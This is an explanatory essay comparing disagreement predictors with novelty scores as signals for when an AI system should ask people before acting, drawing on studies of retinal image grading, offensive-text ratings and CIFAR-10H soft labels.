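# Predicting human disagreement instead of scoring novelty

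## What disagreement predictors and novelty scores measure

An AI system that acts on behalf of other people has to decide, for each option, whether to go ahead or ask them first. For example, a system that runs a shared office building might order supplies, set the heating and handle tenants' requests. If it asks about everything, it saves nobody any time, and within a week people will approve its requests without reading them. But a system that never asks will sooner or later decide something on which the tenants disagree, and some of them will find out only afterwards that there was a decision to make. Before it acts, the system needs a signal of value ambiguity, the state in which people's values do not settle how to judge an option.

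A system could use a novelty score to decide when to ask about an option. The score measures how unlike past data the option is, and the reasoning is that a system should be careful where it lacks experience. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets an object that was not in its training data. The system could instead use a disagreement predictor, a model trained on items that several people have judged, which estimates how much people would disagree about an item nobody has judged yet. Either method gives one number per option, and the system asks when that number passes a threshold.

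### Contestedness and novelty

Annotators, or raters, are people who label or rate items. An item's label distribution is the share of annotators who give each possible answer, and its contestedness is how much their judgements diverge. Several measures summarize a label distribution as one number. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) wanted to find patients whose diagnosis doctors would disagree about. They used the disagreement probability and the variance, and mentioned entropy as another option.

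Suppose ten tenants rate a proposal to allow dogs in the office on Fridays as 1 ("fine"), 2 ("fine with conditions") or 3 ("not fine"). Five answer 1, two answer 2 and three answer 3, so the label distribution is 0.5, 0.2, 0.3.

- The disagreement probability is the chance that two random draws from the distribution differ. It equals one minus the sum of the squared shares: 1 − (0.25 + 0.04 + 0.09) = 0.62.
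- The entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the answers, where p is an answer's share: 0.500 + 0.464 + 0.521 = 1.485 bits. It is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum, 1.585 bits for three answers, when they split evenly.
- The variance is the mean of the squared ratings minus the square of the mean rating: 4.0 − 1.8² = 0.76.

Disagreement probability and entropy don't depend on how far apart the answers are. If the tenants split five to five between "fine" and "fine with conditions", the disagreement probability is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. Both are the same for an even split between "fine" and "not fine", but the variance rises from 0.25 to 1. Variance is therefore the better measure when the answers form a scale, but it is meaningless for unordered categories such as cat, dog and frog.

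Ten raters give only a rough estimate of how a larger population would answer. If half of a large population would answer "fine", the share in a random sample of ten has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) had crowd workers mark which of 16 medical relations a sentence expressed. The spread of answers looked the same with 20 workers per sentence as with 30, but different with 10. In further experiments, it stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence, a number they expect to vary by domain. The formula for disagreement probability also gives slightly low values for small groups, because it includes cases where the same person is drawn twice. If the two tenants drawn from the ten must be different people, the probability rises from 0.62 to 0.69.

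A novelty score, also called an out-of-distribution score, does not use any record of human disagreement. Some methods measure how far an input's internal features are from those of the training data, and others measure a classifier's uncertainty about its answer. *Out-of-distribution* means drawn from a different source or population than the training data, but *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many of these methods measure only atypical features or low confidence, which is not the same thing.

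### Familiar or new, agreed or contested

An option can be familiar or new, and people can agree or disagree about it. The office building provides an example of each of the four combinations.

| Combination | Example | Better to | With a novelty score, the system | With a disagreement predictor, the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, agreed | Reorder the usual printer paper | act | acts | acts |
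| Familiar, contested | Turn the heating down to 19 °C | ask | acts (wrong) | asks |
| New, agreed | Shut off the water when a pipe bursts for the first time | act | asks (wrong) | may go either way |
| New, contested | Put a camera in the kitchen to catch a lunch thief | ask | asks | may go either way |

A novelty score misses the tenants' disagreement about setting the thermostat to 19 °C. They have argued about it every winter, but the building has years of thermostat data, so the setting isn't novel. The score also delays the response to a burst pipe, because no pipe has burst before and the system stops to ask while the water runs. For the kitchen camera, the score leads to the right decision, but only because the option happens to be new as well as contested.

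A disagreement predictor that has learned from the tenants' past judgements should be right about the paper and the heating. Its accuracy on the pipe and the camera depends on what it has learned from other cases, such as that people dislike being filmed and that nobody minds someone stopping a flood. Without such knowledge, it could predict little disagreement about the camera, and the system would then install it. A false alarm over the pipe is a serious mistake too, but at least a person sees it.

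A system that asks whenever either predicted disagreement or novelty is high would catch the camera and heating cases. It would still raise the false alarm over the pipe, and if it met many harmless new things, it would ask about all of them.

### How disagreement became information

For decades, machine learning projects usually treated disagreement among annotators as error. They collected labels and took the majority answer for each item as the ground truth. More careful methods kept the same assumption. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, which *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes as the foundation of a family of methods, assumes that every item has one hidden true label and attributes all disagreement to annotators' mistakes. The algorithm estimates the true labels and each annotator's pattern of mistakes together.

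Aroyo and Welty rejected the assumption, claiming that "disagreement is not noise but signal". In one of their examples, every annotator chose "treats" for the relation in a sentence stating that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus. Annotators split between "treats" and "prevents" for another sentence, which stated that during the war, when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. The split is informative because it reflects that the sentence hints at a relation without stating one, and majority voting would have discarded this information.

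They also object to the standard remedy, which is to write longer guidelines. One set of guidelines from 2002 told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Annotators who followed this rule had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington, D.C., in a sentence about her going elsewhere to get away from it. Agreement rose, but the labels did not improve. Even medical experts agreed with each other on only 30 percent of the sentences in one task. Most of this evidence comes from one kind of task, deciding what medical sentences express. It is enough to show that the spread of labels carries information about the item, but it is weak support for the "new theory of truth" proposed in the article.

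Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that the views involved cannot all hold. She separates plausible variation from errors such as slips of attention. She considers a single true answer a sensible assumption for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often a poor one for "Is this comment toxic?". She divides methods into those that resolve variation, by voting or discarding items with low agreement, and those that embrace it, for instance by training on soft labels, which keep the label distribution instead of only the majority answer. She objects that most papers that proposed methods for learning from variation still evaluated them against the majority label.

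Xu and Jurgens surveyed more than 110 works on language data and found that researchers have since moved from predicting the consensus to predicting individual annotators, then groups, and recently whole label distributions, though they found few models of that last kind. They also cover perspectivist models, which predict how particular people or groups will answer. But Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research published at seven venues between 2020 and 2025, think annotation practice is still caught in a "consensus trap", in which disagreement is treated as technical noise.

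Some disagreement comes from ambiguous items, like the sentence on DDT, and some comes from differing values. Xu and Jurgens report research in which annotators' moral values influenced what they found offensive more than their geographic or cultural background did. Other disagreement comes from carelessness or inconsistency. They also cite a finding that annotators across four language tasks gave inconsistent responses about 25 percent of the time. Raghu and colleagues cite a study of tuberculosis diagnosis in which radiologists disagreed with their colleagues 25 percent of the time and with themselves 20 percent of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between two readers may therefore come from each reader's own inconsistency.

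A system deciding whether to defer should respond differently to each of these sources. If a request is ambiguous, the person who made it can clarify it, and Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI agents should ask clarifying questions instead of reporting only an uncertainty score. If values differ, asking one person to clarify will not help, and the system has to consult the people whom the choice affects. If the raters were careless, there is nothing to ask. A score of 0.62 can come from any of the three. Contestedness is therefore evidence of value ambiguity, but its strength depends on how the labels were produced. Xu and Jurgens distinguish systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. A predictor trained on enough items may therefore average out some of the carelessness, but not any that recurs with the same kind of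 item.

### Grading a signal

Experiments on these signals often report two figures. One is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect detector gives 1, and the measure doesn't require choosing a threshold.

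An AUROC depends on which items count as positives. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a classifier's confidence to tell the kind of small photographs it was trained on from pictures of scenes, and got an AUROC of 0.95. That figure measures how well confidence separates pictures by source, and it doesn't show whether people would agree on what a picture shows. To judge a novelty score as a signal for deferring, we have to count the contested items as the positives. Suppose 20 of 100 options are contested, and 8 of those 20 are new, as are 16 of the 80 agreed ones. A third of the new options are then contested, compared with about a sixth of the familiar ones, so newness carries some information. But a score that only separated new from familiar would reach an AUROC of just 0.6 for contestedness, counting ties as half. If contested and agreed options were new equally often, the AUROC would be 0.5.

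The AUROC can also make a detector look more useful than it is. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that it is not ideal when positives are much rarer than negatives, as they will be for an assistant that does mostly routine work. Suppose 10 options in 1,000 are contested, and a signal catches 8 of them while wrongly flagging a tenth of the rest. Even with those respectable rates, the signal would interrupt people 107 times, 99 of them over uncontested options.

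Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items, for example by predicted and by actual entropy, without dividing the items into contested and agreed. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), which uses it to compare uncertainty scores with the entropy of human labels, notes that the highest achievable value is below 1 because many items have the same human entropy. Ten raters and three possible answers allow only 14 different entropy values, and a score that gives every item a different value cannot reproduce the ties, so a moderate correlation may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks.

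An older distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty underlies both figures. Aleatoric uncertainty is in the labels themselves and would remain even with more data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and would shrink. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure in both cases, but a dictionary would answer the question about the word. They concede that the difference may not matter to an agent that has to decide immediately. It does matter to one that can refuse or wait, such as a system that can ask first.

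Contestedness roughly corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. A system that knew for certain that half the tenants object to 19 °C would have no epistemic uncertainty about this, but it would still have a very good reason to ask. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise says that no epistemic uncertainty remains once the distribution of answers is known exactly, even if several answers keep some probability. The randomness here comes from which tenant is consulted, since each may be quite sure of his own view. Adding the tenant's identity to the data makes part of the variation in answers predictable.

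Novelty belongs with epistemic uncertainty, which one school of thought described by Kirchhof and colleagues defines as distance from the examples already seen. Other schools define it by how many models still fit the data, or by how much those models disagree with one another, which can be high even where people are unanimous. These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same case. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite a remark by Hüllermeier and co-authors that an agent that is epistemically uncertain is also uncertain about the aleatoric part. A disagreement predictor's estimate of how contested an option is should therefore be trusted less when its epistemic uncertainty about that option is high, which is also when the estimate would be most useful.

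### Four degrees of newness

"New" can describe at least four situations. In the mildest, the items are new but come from the same source. For example, a model trained on some of a website's comments is tested on other comments from that site, with the same question asked about them. An ordinary test set contains new items of this kind.

In the next group, the items are altered or come from a different source, but the question stays the same. For example, someone has blurred the photographs, or the comments come from another site. Yang and colleagues call this covariate shift and distinguish it from semantic shift, in which the test data contain classes absent from training. A later survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), divides the field in much the same way.

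A change in the question, or construct shift, is harder to detect from the data. For example, annotators who used to answer "Is this toxic?" now answer "Is this hate speech?", possibly about the same comments. Xu and Jurgens note that a text can be unambiguous under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another, so how contested an item is depends on the question. A novelty score computed only from the comment will not change when the question does. A disagreement predictor with no access to the question will also keep predicting disagreement about toxicity.

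The unprecedented option is at the far end. People have judged neither it nor anything relevantly similar. Surface distance from the training data is a poor guide to whether an option is unprecedented. A rude remark in an unfamiliar dialect may look unlike anything in the training data but cause a familiar disagreement, while a request in ordinary words may raise an issue that nobody has had to consider.

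Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a small mathematical model in which collecting more of the same data does not reduce uncertainty. All the training data concern one kind of case, where the labels are coin flips. The label in a second kind of case depends on a hidden fact that has no effect on the first. However much data of the first kind a learner collects, its uncertainty about the second stays at exactly one bit, but a single observation of the second kind removes it. Young also shows that the change from unlearnable to learnable is gradual. If only a small share of the data comes from the second kind, a sample of n observations barely helps until that share reaches roughly 1/n.

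The proof is sound for the case it describes, but it assumes that the old cases contain no information about the hidden fact. Human values probably don't fit that assumption for most options. The tenants' opinion of a kitchen camera is surely related to what they said about the badge readers at the front door. Only tests on progressively newer material can settle whether such relations extend far enough and whether a model trained on recorded disagreement learns them. The tests need to measure how far along these four degrees a disagreement predictor still ranks options by contestedness better than a novelty score does, and whether it keeps any advantage on an option without precedent or fails in the same way.

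## Retinal photographs: predicting where doctors will disagree

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of blindness, but doctors can treat it if they catch it early. They grade photographs of the retina as 1 (no disease), 2 (mild), 3 (moderate), 4 (severe) or 5 (proliferative, the most advanced form). A patient at grade 3 or above needs to see a specialist immediately, so the worst mistake is to grade a patient 1 or 2 when the correct grade is 3.

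Doctors often disagree about the grade. Raghu and colleagues used a collection of photographs that typically had one to three grades each, from different doctors. On more than 20 percent of the photographs, some doctors chose a grade that called for a referral and others chose one that didn't. The researchers wanted to predict from the photograph alone which patients doctors would disagree about, so that a clinic could arrange a second opinion for them.

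The researchers trained their models on 80 percent of the patients and tested them on the rest. Dividing the collection by patient matters because one patient can have several photographs, and a model trained on one might do well on the others by recognizing the eye. Testing on new patients from the same collection is the mildest of the four degrees of newness. The experiment shows how well a model can predict disagreement from a photograph and which training method works better, but it did not include a novelty score.

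### Two ways to predict disagreement

Direct Uncertainty Prediction computes a score, such as the disagreement probability or the variance, for every photograph with more than one grade. It then trains a model to predict that score from the photograph. Uncertainty via Classification instead trains a classifier to predict the share of doctors who will give each grade, a form of soft-label training, and computes the score from the predicted shares.

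In the direct method, models trained to predict the exact score did poorly, so Raghu and colleagues instead trained them to separate photographs with high disagreement from those with low disagreement. They set the cutoff for disagreement probability at 0.3. When a photograph has two or three grades, the smallest score above zero is 4/9, which occurs when two doctors agree and a third differs, so any disagreement counted as high. They set the cutoff for variance at about 2/9, which is the variance when two of three doctors agree and the third is one grade away.

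There were also too few photographs with several grades to train a large image network well. The best direct models were therefore small networks trained on the internal features of a network that had already learned to grade retinas.

### Why the classifier method overstates disagreement

With unlimited data, the two methods would give the same scores if the model's input included everything the doctors knew. But doctors may also know the patient's age, symptoms and medical history, and the model gets only the photograph.

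Suppose a photograph shows scars on the retina. Half of the patients with such a photograph have had laser treatment for advanced retinopathy, and every doctor who reads their files gives a 5. The other half have scars from an old infection, and every doctor gives a 1. The doctors agree about every patient, so the true disagreement probability is 0. A perfectly trained classifier predicts that half of the grades for this photograph will be 1 and half will be 5. That prediction is correct, but the disagreement probability calculated from it is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. The direct method trains on the patients' own disagreement scores, which are all 0, so it predicts 0.

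The same thing happens whenever hidden facts affect the grade. Let p_h(g) be the share of doctors who give grade g to a patient with history h, and let w_h be the share of patients with that history among those whose photographs look the same.

- The direct method learns the average of the scores, Σ_h w_h (1 − Σ_g p_h(g)²).
- The classifier learns the average of the distributions, p̄(g) = Σ_h w_h p_h(g), which gives a score of 1 − Σ_g p̄(g)².

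Subtracting the direct score from the classifier's score leaves Σ_h w_h p_h(g)² − p̄(g)² for each grade g. This is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean, which is the variance, across histories, of the share of doctors who give that grade. A variance is never negative, so the classifier's score is never too low, and it is too high whenever different histories lead to different shares. In the example, the share of doctors who give a 1 is 0 for half of the patients and 1 for the other half, which has a variance of 0.25. The share who give a 5 has the same variance, and the two add up to the error of 0.5.

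If the score is the variance of the grades, Σ_g g² p(g) − (Σ_g g p(g))², the excess equals the variance of the doctors' average grade across histories. The averages in the example are 1 and 5, so the classifier method gives a variance of 4, the highest possible on this scale, for patients whose doctors all agree. Raghu and colleagues prove the result for every concave measure, including variance and entropy. A measure is concave if a mixture of distributions scores at least as high as the distributions do on average.

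This error raises some scores more than others, so it can affect the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a second photograph always comes with the same history, and doctors split evenly between 1 and 5 over it. The classifier method gives both photographs 0.5, while the direct method gives the first 0 and the second 0.5. In simulations with artificial data of this kind, where the models received numbers without their plus or minus signs, the direct method's AUROC was 5.5 to 9.2 percentage points higher.

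The direct method is unbiased because its average score over all patients equals their average true disagreement, but it can still be wrong about every patient. For example, if doctors agree about half of the patients who could have produced a given photograph and split evenly over the other half, the direct score is 0.25, when the true values are 0 and 0.5. The proof also assumes that the training scores reflect how doctors in general would answer, but scores from a small group are too low on average, as with the ten tenants. With two doctors, the expected disagreement probability is half the true one. Dividing the scores into high and low creates another problem, because a photograph with three grades is more likely to count as high than an equally contested one with two. If doctors in general split evenly, two of them will differ half of the time, but three will fail to agree three quarters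 of the time.

It is also unclear how much medical history the doctors used. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes how doctors graded a closely related collection. They used full-resolution images, and under one protocol they graded three photographs of an eye together. A microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel and an early sign of the disease, can take up a single pixel or less in the small images that an earlier model used. The information missing from the model's input may therefore have been fine detail or another view of the eye, and the proof applies equally well to both.

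The classifier's 0.5 for the scarred retina is still useful because it shows that the model cannot determine whether the patient has advanced retinopathy or none. A system that has only the photograph should consult someone before acting, and one doctor with the patient's file would be enough. The direct score of 0 means only that a second doctor would agree with the first, so a system that went ahead because of it could send a patient with advanced disease home.

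### Results on the photographs

The direct method did better on every measure. The figures below are AUROCs as percentages. The strengthened classifier trains a small network on the same kind of internal features that the best direct models use, and adjusts the confidence of its predictions.

| What the model had to find | Classifier | Strengthened classifier | Best direct model |
|---|---|---|---|
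| High disagreement probability | 73.4% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| High variance | 70.6% | 70.6% | 74.8% |
| High entropy | not reported | 75.5% | 77.2% |

For disagreement probability, strengthening the simple classifier closed 3.2 points of the original 4.7-point gap, so most of the gap came from how Raghu and colleagues had built that classifier. The direct model's remaining 1.5-point lead also depends on its training target. When they trained it on the scores themselves instead of high and low labels, it reached 76.3 percent, slightly below the strengthened classifier. The direct model's lead is larger for variance, and strengthening the classifier did not reduce it.

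Hidden information cannot be the whole explanation either. The researchers also blurred pictures of house numbers and everyday objects and generated three labels for each, with more errors for stronger blur. The model saw the same blurred picture that determined the labels, so in theory both methods could have done equally well. The direct method still scored higher, with 88.0 percent against 75.8 percent on the house numbers and 85.3 percent against 79.1 percent on the objects. Perhaps its task was easier, since it only had to judge how blurred a picture was, while the classifier also had to recognize what was in it.

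### Graded ratings of offensive text

The methods differed much less in a comparison on text. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, used three collections of comments that annotators had rated for offensiveness, hate speech or toxicity on three- or five-point scales. They trained one model to predict the variance of the ratings and others to predict the whole distribution, from which they computed the variance. As with the retinal photographs, the test items came from the same collections as the training items.

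The rank correlation between predicted and actual variance was the same for both methods on offensiveness (0.39) and toxicity (0.31). On hate speech, it was 0.45 for the distribution method and 0.42 for the direct method. These figures are for models that learned the distribution with the earth mover's distance, an error measure that penalizes predictions more the further they are from the actual rating. Direct prediction usually had the smaller squared error, so it came closer to the actual variances, but it didn't rank the comments any better.

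The proof is compatible with this result. Annotators read the same text that the model is given, so they have little extra information about a comment that could make the predicted distribution misleading. Zhang and Çöltekin also trained their direct model on the exact variance, the kind of target that had worked poorly for the retinas. Direct prediction therefore makes most sense where people have information about a case that the model lacks. Where both have the same material, predicting the distribution loses little accuracy and is more informative, because it also shows which answers people are predicted to give.

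One thing a system can compute from a distribution is whether people fall into opposing camps. Zhang and Çöltekin propose an *Opposition Index* for this, which divides the scale into a low, a middle and a high part:

2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of ratings in each part. The index is 1 if half of the annotators choose the low end and half the high end, and 0 if either end is empty. For the ten tenants who were asked about dogs in the office, with shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the index is 2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.48. If they had split evenly between "fine" and "fine with conditions", the index would be 0, although the entropy would still be 1 bit.

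The models distinguished comments with no opposition from those with some, but they underestimated opposition to the most divisive ones, predicting about 0.4 for comments with an actual index near 1. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such comments were rare in the training data, that a few careless ratings can inflate the index, and that some opposition comes from the annotators' own beliefs, which the models can't infer from the comment.

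Even without careless ratings, chance alone would produce part of this gap. Suppose 35 percent of a population would rate a comment low, 30 percent in the middle and 35 percent high, which gives an index of 0.49. If four annotators are drawn from this population, about 9 percent of the time two will rate the comment low and two high, giving a measured index of 1. A selection of the comments with the highest measured values will include many of these chance splits, so even a perfect model would appear to underestimate their indexes. The offensiveness collection had only about four ratings per comment, so the effect there could be considerable.

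A system could partly make up for predictions that are too low by lowering its threshold for asking. But if moderately and extremely divisive options get similar scores, the system can't prioritize the worst conflicts, which people would most want to hear about.

### Disagreement that ends when people talk

Raghu and colleagues also tested their models on a small set of photographs with more thorough labels. Each photograph typically had more than ten grades, mostly from specialists, and a consensus grade that three doctors had reached by discussion. The models had to find photographs whose majority grade differed from the consensus. The best direct model had an AUROC of 81.0 percent and the best classifier 79.0 percent. The researchers used this set only for testing, so the models had never trained on a consensus grade.

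The researchers then ranked the photographs by how far a typical individual grade was from the consensus. The best direct model's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the actual ranking, about the same as that of a ranking based on five doctors' grades. The best classifier reached 0.66. The comparison favored the doctors, because their ranking used the consensus grade and a sample of the same individual grades that defined the actual ranking.

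Two photographs in the paper show why the consensus matters. Every doctor gave the first a grade of 1. Their initial grades for the second varied widely, but after discussion they gave it a 1 as well, so the disagreement did not last.

In a study by Krause and colleagues, three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs separately, then discussed every one they had graded differently until they all agreed. The consensus grade differed from the original majority grade on 113 photographs and was more severe on 97 of them. Without the discussion, the majority grades would have missed 11.9 percent of the cases of moderate or worse disease.

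Many of the original disagreements were mistakes. A specialist examined 193 photographs on which a majority of three other eye doctors had disagreed with the consensus. The most common cause, in 69 of them, was that the doctors had overlooked microaneurysms. In another 39, the disagreement was over whether a mark was a real lesion or an artifact, such as dust on the lens. Such cases need only a second look, because they don't involve a difference in values.

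Other differences came from the grading scale. The specialists found its definitions too imprecise to determine, for example, whether to grade an eye with numerous hemorrhages as moderate or severe, and many disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions. They had also used different rules for a related condition, macular edema. Some referred patients with fatty deposits within two disc diameters (widths of the optic nerve head) of the center of vision, while the standard protocol used one. The panel chose one disc diameter for these photographs but two for another set. Specialists can agree by adopting either rule, so a consensus does not prove that the question had a single right answer before the discussion.

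Discussion does not settle every disagreement. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues had crowd workers discuss disputed cases by text chat in groups of two or three. One task was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic, and the other was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. After two rounds, each worker could keep their original answer, change it or declare the case irresolvable. Groups were less likely to agree if their members attributed the dispute to personal taste, vague definitions or contradictory evidence. The link was strongest for taste. If everyone in a group named it, the odds of agreement were about 12 percent of the odds when nobody did. However, the workers gave these reasons after the discussion, so some groups may have called a case a matter of taste because they had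 failed to agree.

Surprisingly, groups were not significantly less likely to settle disputes about sarcasm than disputes about people and places. A system therefore can't predict from the topic alone that a disagreement will last. Discussion also made workers more accurate in the task about people and places, where some sentences had known answers. Showing workers that others disagreed, without any discussion, did not improve their accuracy, although that comparison involved only a few dozen workers.

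Vague definitions hindered the crowd workers, but the retina specialists resolved many of theirs, likely in part because they could write a more precise rule and apply it to all of their cases. The workers had no authority to do that. The tenants of an office building could likewise define "after hours", but no definition would settle a dispute over a camera in the kitchen.

A model trained only on people's first answers can't distinguish lasting disagreements from those that discussion resolves, because both can produce the same label distribution. To predict which disagreements will last, it would need records of what people thought after discussing the case, which are far more expensive to collect.

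### Patients from another clinic

The direct method is unbiased only for the population that the training cases came from. Its score for a photograph is an average over the training patients who had such photographs, and that average changes if the mix of patients changes.

In the earlier example of a photograph with a direct score of 0.25, doctors agreed about half of the patients and split evenly over the other half. If nine in ten patients with this photograph at a new clinic belong to the group doctors split over, the true average disagreement there is 0.45, but the model still predicts 0.25. A novelty score computed from the photograph would not reveal the error, since the photograph looks the same as before. Finding the error would require new grades from that clinic.

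The proof offers even less for photographs that do look different, perhaps because a clinic uses another camera. It describes the score that a model would learn with unlimited data from one population, and it does not limit how wrong a trained network can be about images unlike those it has seen. The test against consensus grades does not fill this gap. Raghu and colleagues say that their scores transferred well despite a shift in the data, but the shift they describe is in the labels, which came from more doctors, most of them specialists. The AUROC of 81.0 percent is also not comparable with the earlier 78.1 percent, because the models were predicting errors in the majority grade instead of differences between doctors. Krause and colleagues, whose test photographs came from the same network of clinics as much of their training data, recommend testing their own grading model on other cameras,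 regions and patient populations. A disagreement predictor needs the same tests before a clinic elsewhere relies on it.

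## Everyday images: training on the spread of human labels

Anyone can label an everyday photograph, so researchers can cheaply collect many labels for each picture and then test a model on pictures from other sources. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) did both in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, training image classifiers on soft labels and testing them on pictures less and less like those in the training set.

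### Training on a label distribution

A classifier gives each category a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. During training, a loss function measures how far these probabilities are from a target, and an algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the loss. The usual loss function is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = −Σ_k p_k log q_k

Here p_k is the target's probability for category k and q_k is the model's. With a hard label, p_k is 1 for the majority category and 0 for the others. With a soft label, p_k is the share of annotators who chose category k.

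Suppose 60 percent of people call a blurry picture a cat and 40 percent call it a dog. The table shows the loss for four predictions, using natural logarithms.

| Model's probability for "cat" | Loss with the hard label "cat" | Loss with the soft label (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.848 |

The hard-label loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain, and it reaches 0 only at a probability of 1. The soft-label loss is lowest at 0.6. The same is true of any label distribution, because the cross-entropy is the sum of two parts:

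H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first part is the entropy of the human labels, which the model can't change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k), which is 0 when q equals p and positive otherwise. In the example, the entropy is 0.673, so a model that predicts 0.9 has an avoidable loss of 0.311.

Each training step changes a category's score in proportion to p_k − q_k. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, training on the hard label raises the score, because 1 − 0.9 is positive, while training on the soft label lowers it, because 0.6 − 0.9 is negative.

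### Fifty labels for each picture

Peterson and colleagues started from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of color photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories such as cat, dog, ship and truck. They paid 2,571 crowd workers to label the 10,000 pictures in its test set. Each worker saw 200 pictures and chose one of the ten categories for each. An obvious picture appeared every 20 trials to check attention, and the researchers discarded the answers of 14 workers who mislabeled too many of these. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments, an average of 51 per picture. When workers split evenly between two categories, the standard error of each category's share is about 7 percentage points, less than half the error with ten raters.

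The researchers wanted small pictures because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of such different things. Even so, about 30 percent of the pictures accounted for most of the uncertainty. The disagreement in CIFAR-10H is mainly about what a blurry picture shows, so a model that predicts this disagreement well may still be poor at predicting disagreement over values.

### Pictures from other sources

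Peterson and colleagues used eight designs of convolutional network, the standard type of image classifier at the time. They trained each design ten times, on a different 9,000 of the 10,000 pictures each time, and compared soft labels with CIFAR-10's original hard labels. They then tested the networks on four kinds of pictures:

- the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10's own training set, which these networks had not seen;
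- CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new pictures that its creators chose to resemble the original ones;
- CINIC-10, from which they took 210,000 pictures of the same ten categories that came from ImageNet, a much larger collection;
- ImageNet-Far, which contains related things that CINIC-10 leaves out, such as gazelles (which count as deer) and zebras (which count as horses).

Soft labels gave higher accuracy and lower loss for every network on every test set. These are the averages for the nearest and the farthest set:

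| Test set | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Loss, hard labels | Loss, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The paper concludes that soft labels help more as the pictures become less familiar, and the gain does double, from 1 percentage point on CIFAR-10 to 2 on ImageNet-Far. But soft labels removed a smaller share of the mistakes on ImageNet-Far, 4 percent compared with 6 percent, because the hard-label networks made about three times as many mistakes there.

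The fall in loss is larger but harder to interpret. A model that gave each of the ten categories a probability of 10 percent would have a loss of log 10, or 2.3. The hard-label networks did worse than that on ImageNet-Far, even though they were right about half the time, because they were very confident in their wrong answers. Much of the improvement to 1.8 could therefore come from lower confidence on all pictures, rather than a better ability to identify the ambiguous ones.

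These results don't show whether the networks could still predict disagreement. The researchers had human label distributions only for the CIFAR-10H pictures, and they scored the other test sets against a single correct category per picture. Suppose a network gives a shrunken zebra a probability of 0.7 for "horse", the correct category, and 0.3 for "deer". Its loss is −log 0.7, or 0.36, whether people would all say "horse" or split 70/30 between the two. Soft labels produced better classifiers of unfamiliar pictures, but testing whether they also produced better predictors of disagreement would require many human labels for each of those pictures.

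The same is true of the tests with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a picture designed to mislead a network. For these tests, the researchers trained the networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and then fine-tuned them on either hard or soft labels. Under an attack that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, accuracy averaged 20.8 percent with hard labels and 24.5 percent with soft labels. Soft labels gave higher accuracy for five of the eight network designs and lower accuracy for two. They also roughly halved the loss, but the researchers again measured it against the correct category. A stronger attack, which repeats such steps many times, reduced accuracy to 0 percent with hard labels and 1 percent with soft labels, so soft labels offer little defense.

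### Predicting the labels themselves

Peterson and colleagues tested how well the fine-tuned networks predicted people's labels, but only on held-out CIFAR-10H pictures. They also tried other ways to make a network less certain, including mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. Another method gave every picture in a category that category's average soft label. The table shows the loss against people's labels for two of the eight designs.

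| Fine-tuned on | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Category averages | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Each picture's own soft label | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Labels sampled from each picture's distribution | 0.35 | 0.31 |

For VGG, category averages account for 0.12 of the 0.20 total improvement. They show which categories people confuse, such as cats and dogs, but not which particular cats look like dogs. The remaining 0.08 came from information about particular pictures, which a system needs in order to decide when to ask.

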